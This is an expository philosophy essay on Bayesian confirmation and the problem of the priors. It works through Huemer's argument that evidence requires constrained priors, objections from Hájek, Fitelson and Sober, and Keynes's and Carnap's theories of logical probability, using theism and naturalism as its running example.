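# Do Posterior Probabilities Need Objective Priors? Bayesian Confirmation and the Case of Theism and Naturalism

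## Prior, likelihood and posterior probabilities

Bayesian confirmation theory uses probability to study how evidence bears on hypotheses. It centers on Bayes' theorem, which relates three probabilities. The prior probability of a hypothesis is its probability before one takes a given piece of evidence into account. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior probability is the probability of the hypothesis after one takes the evidence into account. Philosophers apply the theorem to scientific theories and to hypotheses about reality as a whole, such as theism and naturalism.

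Philosophers agree on how to calculate posterior probabilities but disagree about where the priors come from. This is called the problem of the priors. Suppose Ruth and Omar share all their evidence. They accept the same physics, the same history of life on Earth and the same reports of religious experience, and they agree on how strongly each item favours one view over another. Ruth concludes that naturalism is probably true and Omar that it is probably false, because they started from different priors. Neither has miscalculated. If rationality limits which priors a person may start from, one of them may be at fault. Otherwise, each has only reported a starting point.

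### Theism and naturalism

Theism is the view that an all-powerful, all-knowing, perfectly good person created and sustains the universe. Naturalism is, roughly, the view that the natural world is all there is. It is often explained as the view that nature is a closed system, meaning that nothing outside nature affects it.

Theism and naturalism could both be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017) describes aesthetic deism, the view that an eternal, all-powerful and all-knowing being made the physical world but cares more about beauty, or about a good story, than about the welfare of creatures. Such a being would be supernatural but would not be the God of theism. Some philosophers also hold that both views are true, because they deny that God is supernatural. This is a minority position. According to the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, naturalism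 has historically opposed traditional religious belief in Western philosophy. The calculations below treat the two views as incompatible.

If naturalism has a probability of 0.4, the remaining 0.6 belongs to its negation, which includes theism, aesthetic deism and every other non-naturalist view. Theism might have most of that 0.6 or almost none of it, so an argument against naturalism is not by itself an argument for theism.

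### What "probably" means

The word "probably" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes a person's degree of confidence, the support that evidence gives to a claim, and a physical feature of the world.

A credence is a degree of confidence, from 0 to 1. Someone who is 70 per cent confident that it will rain in Canberra this week has a credence of 0.7 that it will. An epistemic probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. For example, seismological and geological data may make a major Californian earthquake this decade probable, even if no one has drawn that conclusion. A physical chance is a property of a system in the world. A radium atom, for example, has a chance of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year.

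A frequency is the share of cases in which something happens. Miller (2018), in *The intrinsic probability of theism*, describes a person who has seen five cars in a row, all red. The frequency of red among the five is 1, but nobody should be certain that the next car will be red. To predict the next car's color, the observer needs some prior idea of how likely a red car is.

Naturalism has no useful frequency, since there is only one reality to inspect, and no known physical process gave it a chance of being true. "Naturalism is probably true" must therefore express either a credence or an epistemic probability. Ruth's and Omar's statements can both be correct if each is only reporting their own credence, but they contradict each other if they are claims about what the shared evidence supports.

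### The rules of probability

Andrey Kolmogorov published the standard axioms in 1933. In their simplest form there are three:

- No probability is less than 0.
- A proposition that must be true has probability 1.
- If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

For a fair die, the third axiom gives the probability of an even number as 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. The axioms also imply that the probabilities of a hypothesis and its negation sum to 1. Bayesians hold that rational credences obey these axioms, and they call credences that do so coherent. A person's credences of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation are incoherent, because they sum to 1.05.

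The conditional probability of H given E, written P(H | E), is the probability that H and E are both true divided by the probability of E, provided that P(E) is above 0. The probability that a fair die shows 1, given that it shows an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

The axioms apply to credences at one moment. For changes over time, most Bayesians add conditionalization, the rule that a person who learns E, and nothing else, should adopt the old value of P(H | E) as the new credence in H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this into steps. The person lowers to 0 the credence in every possibility that E rules out, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The intuitive reason for using a common factor is that E alone does not distinguish between two possibilities in which it is true, so someone who was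 twice as confident in one as in the other should remain so.

### Bayes' theorem

The theorem follows in two lines from the definition of conditional probability. The probability that H and E are both true can be written in either order:

$$P(H \mid E)\,P(E) = P(E \mid H)\,P(H)$$

Dividing both sides by P(E) gives the ordinary form:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The left side is the posterior, P(H) is the prior and P(E | H) is the likelihood. The remaining term, P(E), is the probability of the evidence whichever hypothesis is true. It is an average of the likelihoods, with the priors as weights:

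$$P(E) = P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)$$

Here ¬H is the negation of H. One can avoid P(E) altogether by writing the theorem once for H and once for ¬H and dividing the first by the second. P(E) cancels, which leaves the odds form:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

The posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. If L is the likelihood ratio and p is the prior probability, the posterior probability is pL / (pL + 1 − p). For a given L, the posterior depends only on the prior.

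An invented example shows how much that matters. Let E be some fact about the world that Ruth and Omar both accept, and suppose they agree that its probability is 0.2 if naturalism is true and 0.1 if naturalism is false. The likelihood ratio is 2. Ruth's prior for naturalism is 0.5 and Omar's is 0.1. Each of them spreads credence over four possibilities:

| Possibility | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
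| Naturalism true, E true | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Naturalism true, E false | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Naturalism false, E true | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Naturalism false, E false | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| **Posterior for naturalism, given E** | **0.67** | **0.18** |

When they conditionalize on E, the second and fourth rows drop to 0. Ruth has 0.10 and 0.05 left, so her posterior probability for naturalism is two thirds. Omar has 0.02 and 0.09 left, so his is two elevenths.

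The likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.1 are stipulated, and real ones are harder to determine. In *Probability and Inductive Logic* (2023), the philosopher Antony Eagle points out that the content of a hypothesis often fixes its likelihoods. For example, the hypothesis that a die is biased may include the chance of a six. Naturalism includes no chance for the existence of, say, conscious animals. The likelihood on "naturalism is false" is even harder to determine, since it is an average over theism, aesthetic deism and the rest, weighted by their own probabilities.

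### Two senses of "confirm"

E confirmed naturalism for both Ruth and Omar in the sense that it raised the probability of naturalism, from 0.5 to 0.67 for Ruth and from 0.1 to 0.18 for Omar. In another sense, E confirmed naturalism only for Ruth, who now finds it more probable than not. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew this distinction in 1962, as Fitelson recounts in *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*. Carnap called the probability of a hypothesis on the evidence its "firmness", and the amount that new evidence adds its "increase in firmness".

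For any prior strictly between 0 and 1, E raises the probability of a hypothesis if the likelihood ratio is above 1 and lowers it if the ratio is below 1. Whether the hypothesis ends up probable also depends on the prior. Evidence can also count against a hypothesis and still leave it probable. If a person starts with a probability of 0.95 for naturalism and meets evidence with a likelihood ratio of one half, the probability falls only to about 0.90. Many arguments about God establish, at best, that the evidence raises or lowers a probability. "The evidence supports naturalism" can mean that the evidence raises the probability of naturalism or that it makes naturalism probable, and a speaker who has shown the first can easily seem to have shown the second.

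The geological dispute that Eagle recounts has the same structure. The geologist J Harlen Bretz proposed that a gigantic flood had carved the Channeled Scablands, a maze of dry channels in the state of Washington. The flood would explain the landscape very well, but for years most geologists rejected it because nobody knew of a source for so much water. Opinion moved after researchers found evidence of a lake of some 2,100 cubic kilometres behind a dam of ice. The geologists' low prior rested on other things they knew, so further evidence could correct it. Ruth and Omar can't resolve their disagreement this way, because they already agree about all the evidence there is.

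### Prior and intrinsic probability

A probability is a prior only relative to some piece of evidence. After Ruth has taken E into account, 0.67 becomes her prior for the next piece. If three more pieces arrive, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 given everything learned before it, Ruth's probability rises to 0.94 and Omar's to 0.64. Agreed evidence can bring people closer together, though how close depends on how much of it there is and how far apart they began.

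The intrinsic probability of a hypothesis is its probability before any empirical evidence is considered, and it depends only on the hypothesis's content. One widely accepted factor is specificity. A more specific hypothesis has more ways to be false, so "a god exists and there is an afterlife" cannot be more probable than "a god exists". Philosophers disagree about whether other factors, such as simplicity, also matter.

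Intrinsic probability cannot be a credence that somebody once held, because nobody considered naturalism before learning that the world contains living things. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out a related puzzle in science. Einstein argued for general relativity from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. If scientists already gave that fact a probability of 1, conditionalizing on it could change nothing, yet it plainly counted in the theory's favour. Eagle answers that "prior" and "posterior" need not describe a person's earlier and later states of mind. One can ask how a fact bears on a theory from a standpoint that leaves the fact out, even if nobody has ever occupied that standpoint. For naturalism and theism, the relevant standpoint leaves out everything empirical, and one can reasonably doubt whether it yields definite probabilities.

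Miller offers a reason not to give up too soon. Many people are content to give a rough posterior for God's existence, and anyone who also has a view of the strength of the evidence is committed to an intrinsic probability. If Ruth says that naturalism is 90 per cent probable and that the total evidence favours it by a likelihood ratio of 2, she is committed to an intrinsic probability of about 0.82 for naturalism. The calculation leaves open whether 0.82 is reasonable.

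### From subjective to objective Bayesianism

Subjective Bayesians hold that any coherent priors are rationally permissible. On this view, someone with suitable priors could see a hundred ravens, all black, and rationally become less confident that the next one will be black. Objective Bayesians hold that rationality constrains priors beyond the probability axioms.

Proposed constraints on priors range from mild to strict. A mild one, which David Lewis named the Principal Principle, requires credences to match known physical chances. For example, anyone who knows that a coin is fair should have a credence of 1/2 in heads, unless they have better information about the toss. The strictest view is that each body of evidence allows exactly one rational response. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, treats a unique prior for every proposition as the ideal,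 but adds that much more modest constraints could be enough to defend learning from experience.

On the most subjective view, Ruth and Omar are both rational. If there is only one rational prior, at least one of them is irrational. If rationality permits any prior for naturalism from 0.3 to 0.6, then Ruth's prior of 0.5 is permitted and Omar's prior of 0.1 is not. After evidence that favors naturalism with a likelihood ratio of 2, the permitted posteriors would range from 0.46 to 0.75.

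Philosophers disagree about how tightly priors are constrained and whether they need to be. In *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, Huemer (2017) argues that if only coherence constrains priors, nothing constrains posteriors either, and no evidence objectively supports any conclusion. Defenders of epistemic probability hold that degrees of support are objective relations, which people's credences may fail to match. Subjective Bayesians reply that rationality requires only coherent priors and conditionalization. Likelihoodists compare how well theism and naturalism fit the evidence, without using priors. Other philosophers represent a rational state of opinion by a range of probabilities, and some deny that hypotheses like theism and naturalism have probabilities at all.

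Those who want objective priors must also explain how to assign them. The oldest proposal is the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. Huemer tries to avoid the principle's paradoxes by applying it to the explanatorily most basic alternatives. Richard Swinburne, a philosopher of religion, relies heavily on simplicity and argues that theism is a very simple hypothesis. Another approach divides probability among symmetrical families of world views, so that a specific doctrine such as theism receives only part of its family's probability.

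## Huemer's argument that evidence needs justified priors

Ruth and Omar accept the same evidence but reach different probabilities for naturalism because they started from different priors. Huemer argues that this can happen with any hypothesis, as long as the evidence falls short of proof. If all coherent priors were reasonable, a chemist who said the evidence supports the view that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen would only be describing their own outlook. Huemer thinks the evidence obviously does support that view, and concludes that some coherent priors are unreasonable.

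*There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning* presents this as an argument against empiricism, the view that beliefs about the world can be justified only by observation and what follows from it. Philosophers call a justification a priori if it does not come from observation. One can set the argument out in six steps:

1. Reasoning that goes beyond the evidence justifies a conclusion only if the conclusion is probable given the evidence.
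2. That probability depends on the conclusion's prior probability and on the likelihoods.
3. If all coherent priors are permissible, then so are all posteriors.
4. Observation cannot by itself rule out the unsuitable priors, because any inference from observation relies on priors of its own.
5. Evidence does objectively support some conclusions.
6. Therefore people have some a priori justification for ruling out some coherent priors.

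In the opening step, Huemer claims only that a person who reasons from evidence needs some justification for rejecting the probability assignments on which the conclusion would be improbable. He doesn't claim that justification is just high probability, or that scientists calculate with Bayes' theorem.

"Evidence needs priors" can mean that a posterior needs some prior, that it needs a prior constrained by more than coherence, or that it needs a uniquely correct prior. Subjective Bayesians accept the first claim but disagree with Huemer about whether priors must meet constraints beyond coherence.

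### Does a posterior need any prior?

In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Huemer argues that evidence cannot give a probability to a hypothesis that had none before. On the usual definition, P(H | E) is the ratio of P(H & E) to P(E), so it has no value if either of these has none. This is true however much evidence there is. Even if E contains everything that anyone has ever learned, P(E) is the probability of that whole body of information before any of it came in. So someone who says that naturalism had no probability before the evidence, and is now 90 per cent probable because of it, needs some other account of where the 90 per cent came from.

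Different prior probabilities can lead to different predictions even after a large sample. Huemer considers a process that produces either outcome A or outcome B on every occasion. One coherent probability assignment treats the occasions like separate tosses of a coin known to be fair, so the probability of another A is still 1/2 after any number of A's in a row. On another coherent assignment, the probability of another A after *i* A's in a row is (*i* + 1)/(*i* + 2), or about 0.999 after a thousand A's and even closer to 1 after a million.

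Suppose that a cautious person refuses to give any probability for the first thousand occasions and uses the formula (*i* + 1)/(*i* + 2) from then on. Huemer replies that this person has adopted the second assignment and merely declined to state its early part. If preferring that assignment was arbitrary at the start, preferring its results later is just as arbitrary.

### Hájek's objection

The argument from missing priors relies on the ratio definition of conditional probability, which Alan Hájek (2003) rejects in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*. He argues that people had the concept long before Kolmogorov wrote down a formula for it, so the formula can be wrong.

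One of his counterexamples involves a fair coin. The probability that it lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is plainly 1/2. But we are told nothing about Joe, so a rational person may assign no probability to Joe tossing it fairly. The ratio is then one undefined quantity over another, even though the conditional probability is 1/2.

A defender of the ratio might answer that one can know a ratio without knowing its terms. If two children balance on a seesaw, for example, we know their weights are equal without knowing either weight. Hájek replies that the children do have weights, but the probability that Joe tosses the coin may not exist.

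Another example is a point chosen at random on the surface of a perfect sphere. Given that the point lies on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is 1/2. But the equator has no area, so the probability of landing on it is 0, and the ratio is undefined. Hájek concludes that conditional probability is the basic notion, and he keeps the ratio as a constraint on it when both terms have exact values and the denominator is above 0. In *Conditional Probabilities*, Easwaran surveys the debate and presents the ratio as the typical definition and Hájek as the most prominent of those who reject it.

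If Hájek is right, P(H | E) can have a value when P(E) has none, so a missing prior does not strictly imply a missing posterior. Huemer calls the objections powerful but answers them only in a footnote to *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*. He says that even if conditional probabilities can exist on their own, Hájek's view gives no way to find the value of P(H | E) in the cases at issue, so opponents of a priori probability should still regard it as indeterminate.

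Huemer's reply is sound but limited. In Hájek's examples, the coin's fairness, the symmetry of the sphere, or logic settles the answer without a prior. Logic can do so because the probability of any possible claim, given that claim itself, is 1. None of these settles the probability of naturalism given the history of life and the reports of religious experience. Someone could still insist that this conditional probability is basic and equals 0.9, but others could just as coherently insist on 0.2, and the first person would have to explain why 0.9 is better. So Hájek's objection shows that a prior is not strictly needed, but it does not remove the need to justify one coherent assignment against its rivals, and the rest of Huemer's case depends on that need.

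### If any prior is allowed, any posterior is allowed

The next step uses the formula for the posterior, pL / (pL + 1 − p), where p is the prior and L the likelihood ratio. Hold L fixed at any finite value above 0. If the prior is 0, the posterior is 0, and if the prior is 1, the posterior is 1. In between, the posterior rises continuously as the prior rises. (Its slope is L divided by the square of pL + 1 − p, which is always positive.) Every posterior from 0 to 1 therefore comes from exactly one prior. One can also run the formula backwards. If q is the posterior that somebody wants, the prior that produces it is

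$$p = \frac{q}{q + L(1 - q)}$$

Suppose the evidence is strong, with a likelihood ratio of 100. Someone who wanted to remain undecided, with a posterior of 0.5, would need a prior of 0.5 divided by 50.5, or about 0.0099. The table gives the priors needed for other posteriors and strengths of evidence.

| Desired posterior | Prior needed if L = 2 | Prior needed if L = 100 | Prior needed if L = 10,000 |
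|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.0011 | 0.000011 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.083 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.0098 |

Two people who agree that L is 100 can both calculate correctly and still reach posteriors of 0.1 and 0.99, if one starts from a prior of 0.0011 and the other from 0.5. Huemer's Divergence Principle says that for any body of evidence, two people's priors can be chosen so that their posteriors are as far apart as one likes. Subjective Bayesians often cite theorems on which two people with different priors converge once they have enough evidence, however much that is. Huemer instead asks whether all rational people must agree on what the evidence available at a given time supports.

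Some Bayesians forbid priors of exactly 0 or 1 for serious hypotheses. A person may still start as close to 0 as necessary, so every posterior strictly between 0 and 1 remains available. The formula has exceptions at the extremes. If the evidence is impossible unless H is true, L has no finite value and the evidence proves H. A prior of exactly 0 stays at 0 if the likelihood ratio is finite. This could matter for theism, because Huemer (2025), in *The Probability of God*, lists arguments that the God of theism is impossible. One is that an omniscient being would already know all its own future actions and so could not act freely. If such an argument is sound, theism has a prior of 0. Huemer regards all these arguments as controversial.

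### The likelihood ratio can depend on priors too

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone agrees on L. People who agree on L can at least say whether the evidence counts for or against a hypothesis, even if they disagree about its final probability. In *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, Huemer argues that subjective Bayesians are not entitled even to this much. The probability axioms determine a likelihood only if the hypothesis entails the evidence or rules it out, and interesting scientific theories hardly ever do either.

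Burning hydrogen in oxygen produces water with the same mass as the gases consumed, and passing an electric current through water releases hydrogen and oxygen. The theory that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen doesn't entail either result, since there might have been no way to separate or combine them. The results are also consistent with the theory that water consists of sodium and uranium, since burning might turn hydrogen into sodium and oxygen into uranium, and the current might turn them back. This theory is ridiculous, but someone with coherent probabilities could give the results the same probability on it as on the standard theory, and would then deny that the experiments favour hydrogen and oxygen over sodium and uranium.

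A further complication is that the negation of naturalism covers many different views. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some fact has a probability of 0.2 if naturalism is true, 0.4 if theism is true and 0.05 on the remaining views. Two people accept all three figures and differ only in how they divide their priors among naturalism's rivals. The first gives theism three quarters of the prior probability that does not go to naturalism. The fact then has a probability of about 0.31 if naturalism is false, so L is 0.64 and the fact counts against naturalism. The second gives theism only a tenth of that prior probability. The fact then has a probability of 0.085 if naturalism is false, so L is about 2.4 and the fact counts in favour of naturalism.

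### Vats, precognition and grue

Huemer uses three examples to show that ordinary good reasoning already relies on priors. One compares the ordinary hypothesis, that a person is living a life in the early twenty-first century, with the hypothesis that the person is a brain that scientists keep in a vat and stimulate to simulate that life perfectly. Both hypotheses predict exactly the same experiences, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and no experience can change their relative probability. Anyone who believes the ordinary hypothesis and regards the other as crazy must therefore be relying on a difference in prior probability. Some philosophers would object that only the ordinary hypothesis predicts that people will see real trees, because a brain in a vat sees none. For readers who count seeing real trees as evidence, Huemer offers the sodium and uranium theory as a substitute.

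The precognition example comes from the psychologist Daryl Bem, who in 2011 reported nine experiments on whether people can sense future events. Eight gave statistically significant results in favour. In one, participants guessed which of two curtains would have a picture behind it, and a computer then chose the picture and its location at random. When the picture turned out to be erotic, participants had guessed right significantly more often than chance would predict.

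Huemer was not persuaded, and thought the results were due to luck. Many scientists react the same way to reports of psychic powers, though they would accept similar statistics for a more plausible hypothesis. The formula explains why, since the posterior depends on the prior as well as the evidence. If the results had a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of precognition (an invented figure), they would raise a prior of one in a million to about one in a thousand, and a prior of 0.5 to 0.999.

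The third example is Nelson Goodman's word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and was observed before now, or if it is blue and was not observed before now. Suppose a person has seen 100 shamrocks, all green and therefore all grue. If past green shamrocks support the prediction that the next one will be green, past grue shamrocks might seem to support the prediction that the next one will be grue, and therefore blue. The two inferences have the same form and rest on the same observations.

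The difference lies in a conditional probability. Sensible people think unobserved shamrocks are much more likely to match observed ones in being green than in being grue, because they don't think that when someone first looks at a plant affects its colour. The probability axioms don't require this, so a person who expects the next shamrock to be blue can still be coherent.

### Why observation cannot supply the priors

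An empiricist can reply that evidence does need priors, but that earlier evidence justifies them. In the precognition example, sceptics can point to a long history of hoaxes and failed replications, so their low prior seems to come from experience. Similarly, people might trust "green" over "grue" because predictions with ordinary colour words have worked in the past.

Huemer accepts that the history of hoaxes is relevant. But inferring from it that the next report is probably mistaken also requires suitable priors. Someone might start out thinking that psychic powers fail in the laboratory until the year of Bem's experiments and work thereafter. The past failures would fit that view perfectly. Using still earlier evidence to rule it out raises the same problem. The chain of evidence can't go back forever, so it must end at priors that no observation supports.

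The regress arises in a common argument that assigns naturalism a high prior, before considering the arguments from consciousness or religious experience, because scientists have explained many things without appeal to gods. This is a legitimate use of "prior", but the success of science is itself evidence. Its effect depends on how probable naturalism was without it and how much more likely it is under naturalism than under rival views. A theist who expected God to create an orderly world would not be surprised by that success.

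In 1912, Bertrand Russell made a related argument that reasoning from past cases relies on a principle of induction, which experience could not justify without circularity. Critics reply that a good reasoner need only follow a good rule, without first having grounds for believing the rule is good, just as people recognise knowledge without being able to define it. In *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, Huemer leaves open whether this reply defeats Russell. His own argument requires a reasoner to have credences about ordinary matters, such as whether the hundredth shamrock will be green, but not beliefs about rules or good reasoning. Such credences function much more like premises than rules do.

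One could also escape the regress by accepting that evidence never gives us reason to believe anything beyond the evidence itself. Huemer points out that this is an odd way to save empiricism, which owed much of its appeal to the success of science. On this proposal, we would have no more reason to accept modern astronomy than to think that the Earth rests on a giant turtle.

### The straight rule

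An empiricist might look instead for a rule that turns observations into probabilities without any prior. The best-known candidate is the straight rule, which Hans Reichenbach defended in 1938. Under this rule, if *m* of the *n* A's observed so far were F, the probability that the next A will be F is *m*/*n*.

Huemer shows that the rule can give two answers to one question. Suppose a person has seen a green shamrock, then a brown one, then another green one. What is the probability that the next two will both be green?

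Two of the first three plants were green, so the probability that the fourth is green is 2/3. If it is, three of four will have been green, and the probability that the fifth is green will be 3/4. The probability that both are green is therefore 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.

One can also count pairs. The three observed shamrocks form three pairs, and only one, the first and third, is all green. The observed frequency of all-green pairs is 1/3, so the rule gives a probability of 1/3.

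A defender could avoid this particular conflict by restricting the rule to single objects. Huemer grants that some such repair may work, but he has a more general objection to any rule of this kind. If the rule's results don't match those of conditionalizing from some coherent prior, the rule conflicts with the probability axioms. If they do match, other coherent priors give different results, and the empiricist needs a reason to reject those priors. The empiricist can't get that reason from observation without restarting the regress.

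This is the strongest part of the argument against empiricism, because it doesn't depend on the faults of any particular rule. A rule with no symbol for a prior may still commit its user to one set of priors over others.

### The dilemma for naturalism

When Ruth concludes that naturalism is probably true, Omar can ask where her prior of 0.5 came from. If she says that rationality requires a prior of 0.5, or something close to it, she must explain why, and no such explanation is generally accepted. If she says that 0.5 is simply where she started, her calculation is correct but gives Omar no reason to change his mind.

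Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, raised this dilemma against the theist philosopher Alvin Plantinga. He had argued that naturalism and evolutionary theory are probably not both true, given that human minds are generally reliable, partly because he took this combination and traditional theism to have "comparable" prior probabilities. Fitelson and Sober object that Bayesians have never made sense of an objective basis for priors, and that nobody has stated a consistent version of the principle of indifference. If the priors are only degrees of belief, they have no "probative force". One person may give naturalism and theism similar priors while another gives them very different ones, and neither has grounds to criticize the other.

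In *Probability and defeaters*, Plantinga (2003) admitted a different error in this argument. He had confused the probability, before any evidence, that human minds are reliable with the probability that they are reliable given background knowledge. He then limited his reply to a separate argument, that belief in naturalism and evolution undermines itself. So he, too, left open the question of where comparable priors would come from.

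Huemer's account of personal priors is close to that of Fitelson and Sober. He distinguishes what people are committed to from what they have good reason to believe. If someone believes a claim for no reason and it entails a second claim, they are committed to the second but have no good reason to believe it. Similarly, Ruth's prior commits her to a posterior of two thirds, but she has no good reason to hold that posterior unless something justifies the prior.

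Huemer and Sober draw opposite conclusions from this shared criticism. Huemer concludes that there are objective constraints on priors, though nobody has fully described them. Sober recommends doing without priors that lack an objective basis and instead comparing hypotheses by how probable each makes the evidence.

Huemer accepts that some coherent priors are irrational, although nobody can yet say systematically which ones. He says this is inconvenient, whereas the alternative, that nobody is justified in believing that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen instead of sodium and uranium, is incredible. Philosophers have also failed to define knowledge, but few people conclude from this that knowledge doesn't exist.

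That comparison is persuasive about water because almost everyone is more confident about the chemistry than about any theory of probability. It doesn't carry over to naturalism, because informed people disagree about whether the evidence makes naturalism probable, so nobody can assume that it does and infer that rationality favours a suitable prior. In *The Probability of God*, Huemer gives no number for theism and wonders to what extent he has a prior credence in God at all. He adds that nobody has a good general account of how to assign such priors.

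### How much constraint the argument requires

Huemer's argument needs only some limits on which priors are rational. As he says, such limits don't imply that each hypothesis has one correct prior. Perhaps no number is the uniquely rational prior for the claim that the Earth rests on the back of a giant turtle, but it would still be irrational to be 99 per cent confident of it before any relevant experience.

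If the likelihood ratio is L, a posterior above one half requires a prior above 1/(1 + L). With a ratio of 100 the prior must be above about 0.0099, and with a ratio of 2 it must be above one third. If the total evidence favours naturalism by a ratio of 2, and rationality forbids a prior for naturalism below 0.4, then every rational person who accepts that ratio will think naturalism more probable than not, even if their exact probabilities differ.

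But a constraint on priors beyond coherence, such as a rule that forbids priors below one in a billion, could still leave people free to find naturalism very improbable on the same evidence. Someone who claims that the evidence makes naturalism probable for any rational person must defend a high enough lower limit on its prior, as well as the likelihood ratio. Arguments for constraining priors about water and shamrocks do not by themselves establish such a limit for priors about the whole of reality.

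A uniquely correct prior is necessary only for the stronger claim that exactly one posterior is rational. When L is fixed, each prior gives a different posterior, so there can be exactly one rational posterior only if there is exactly one rational prior. People who say that the evidence makes naturalism precisely 90 per cent probable, and that any other figure is a mistake, are therefore committed to a uniquely correct prior, but people who say only that naturalism is probable are not.

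The argument also leaves open what would justify the constraints. Huemer thinks people can see by intuition that certain constraints on probability are correct. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, looks for the justification outside the mind by extending reliabilism to priors. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it tends to be true across relevantly similar situations. Priors would likewise be justified if they tend to be accurate across such situations. Accuracy here means closeness to the truth, since credences can't themselves be true or false. If it is raining, a credence of 0.9 in rain is more accurate than one of 0.2.

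Beddor turns to reliability on the grounds that the familiar constraints are either too weak or too strong. A rule against certainty would stop a person from being sure that the moon is made of green cheese, but not from being 99 per cent sure. Beddor argues that spreading probability evenly over all hypotheses is too strong a constraint. It would give worlds in which the past is no guide to the future as much weight as worlds in which it is, so people could never learn from experience.

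Huemer considers this kind of theory in *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*. He rejects it as an account of justification, but argues that it would not help the empiricist even if it were correct, since priors that are justified because they happen to be accurate are still not justified by observation. He describes the result as a theory of innate justified beliefs.

Reliability may be a good answer to sceptical doubts about the senses, where both sides agree on how people ordinarily form beliefs. It is harder to use in the dispute between Ruth and Omar. A high prior for naturalism is accurate if naturalism is true here and in all relevantly similar situations, but inaccurate if theism is true in all of them. Ruth and Omar would have to settle which view is true before they could tell whose prior was reliable.

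## Probability as an objective degree of support

An objective epistemic probability would be a relation between evidence and a hypothesis that holds to the same degree whatever anyone believes. Unlike the reliability of a prior, it would not depend on which view is true. If Ruth and Omar's shared evidence supports naturalism to one particular degree, at least one of them has the wrong credence.

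### Keynes's logical relation

The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *The Meaning of Probability*, compares probability to distance. A town can be three miles away only from some particular place, and a claim can be probable only relative to some body of evidence. People who call a claim "probable" without qualification usually have their own evidence in mind. New evidence gives the claim a new probability, but its probability on the old evidence stays the same, just as the town remains three miles from where a traveller set out.

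Probability is therefore relative to a person's evidence, but nothing else about the person matters. Keynes thinks that someone who says Darwin gave good grounds for natural selection is claiming that a real relation holds between Darwin's evidence and his conclusion, not just reporting an inclination to agree with him. This relation is of the same kind as the one between the premises and conclusion of a valid proof, only weaker. Entailment is the limiting case, with a probability of 1.

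Keynes thought that nobody could define this relation in simpler terms. In *Probability in Relation to the Theory of Knowledge* (1921), he says that people know it by direct acquaintance, much as someone who understands "yellow" and "colour" can know that yellow is a colour. A person who sees that the evidence supports a claim to a certain degree is justified in believing it to that degree, even if the claim turns out to be false. Keynes also allows that some people, or even everyone, may be unable to perceive some probability relations. On his theory, the evidence could support naturalism to a definite degree that nobody can discern.

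### Carnap's attempt to calculate it

Carnap hoped to calculate degrees of support from the structure of a language. A language that can express only whether each of three balls is white allows eight complete descriptions of the balls, which Carnap called state-descriptions. Each state-description is given a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The probability of any statement is the total weight of the state-descriptions on which it is true, and conditional probabilities follow by division. The only remaining question is how to choose the weights.

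Giving each state-description the obvious weight of 1/8 rules out learning from experience. The probability that the third ball is white, given that the first two were, is then 1/8 divided by 2/8, or 1/2, the same as before any ball was drawn.

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap preferred a different method, which gives equal weight to each possible number of white balls (none, one, two or three) and then divides that weight equally among the state-descriptions with that number. "All three white" gets 1/4. The description in which only the third ball is not white gets 1/12, because three descriptions share the 1/4 for two white balls. The probability that the first two balls are white is the sum of these, 1/3, so the probability that the third is white given that the first two are is 1/4 divided by 1/3, or 3/4.

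Both methods are coherent, and both treat all the balls alike. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), Carnap described infinitely many more. He required that it should not matter which ball is which, or which colour is which. He also required that the probability of the next ball having a given colour should depend only on how many balls one has seen and how many of them had that colour. With some technical assumptions, these conditions lead to the formula

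$$P(\text{next is of kind } i) = \frac{n_i + \lambda/k}{n + \lambda}$$

Here *k* is the number of kinds, *n* is the number of things observed, and *n*ᵢ is how many of them were of kind *i*. The conditions don't determine λ, which measures how slowly observation changes the starting probabilities. The table gives the results for someone who has seen ten balls, all white, when the only kinds are white and not white.

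| Value of λ | Probability that the next ball is white |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.67 |
| Infinite | 0.5 |

A λ of 0 gives the straight rule, an infinite λ gives the method on which nobody learns from evidence, and a λ of 2 gives the method Carnap preferred in 1950, which here agrees with Laplace's rule of succession. Carnap found no principle of logic that picks out one value, and he came to treat the choice as partly practical. So λ works like a prior. Two people who accept Carnap's whole system could still disagree, as Ruth and Omar do, because they started from different values.

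Carnap's system also can't distinguish "green" from "grue", because the two words have the same logical form and his calculation uses only the forms of sentences. Later defenders of objective support, such as Swinburne and the philosopher Timothy Williamson, therefore hold that support depends on the content of the propositions. This avoids the grue problem, but degrees of support can no longer be calculated mechanically.

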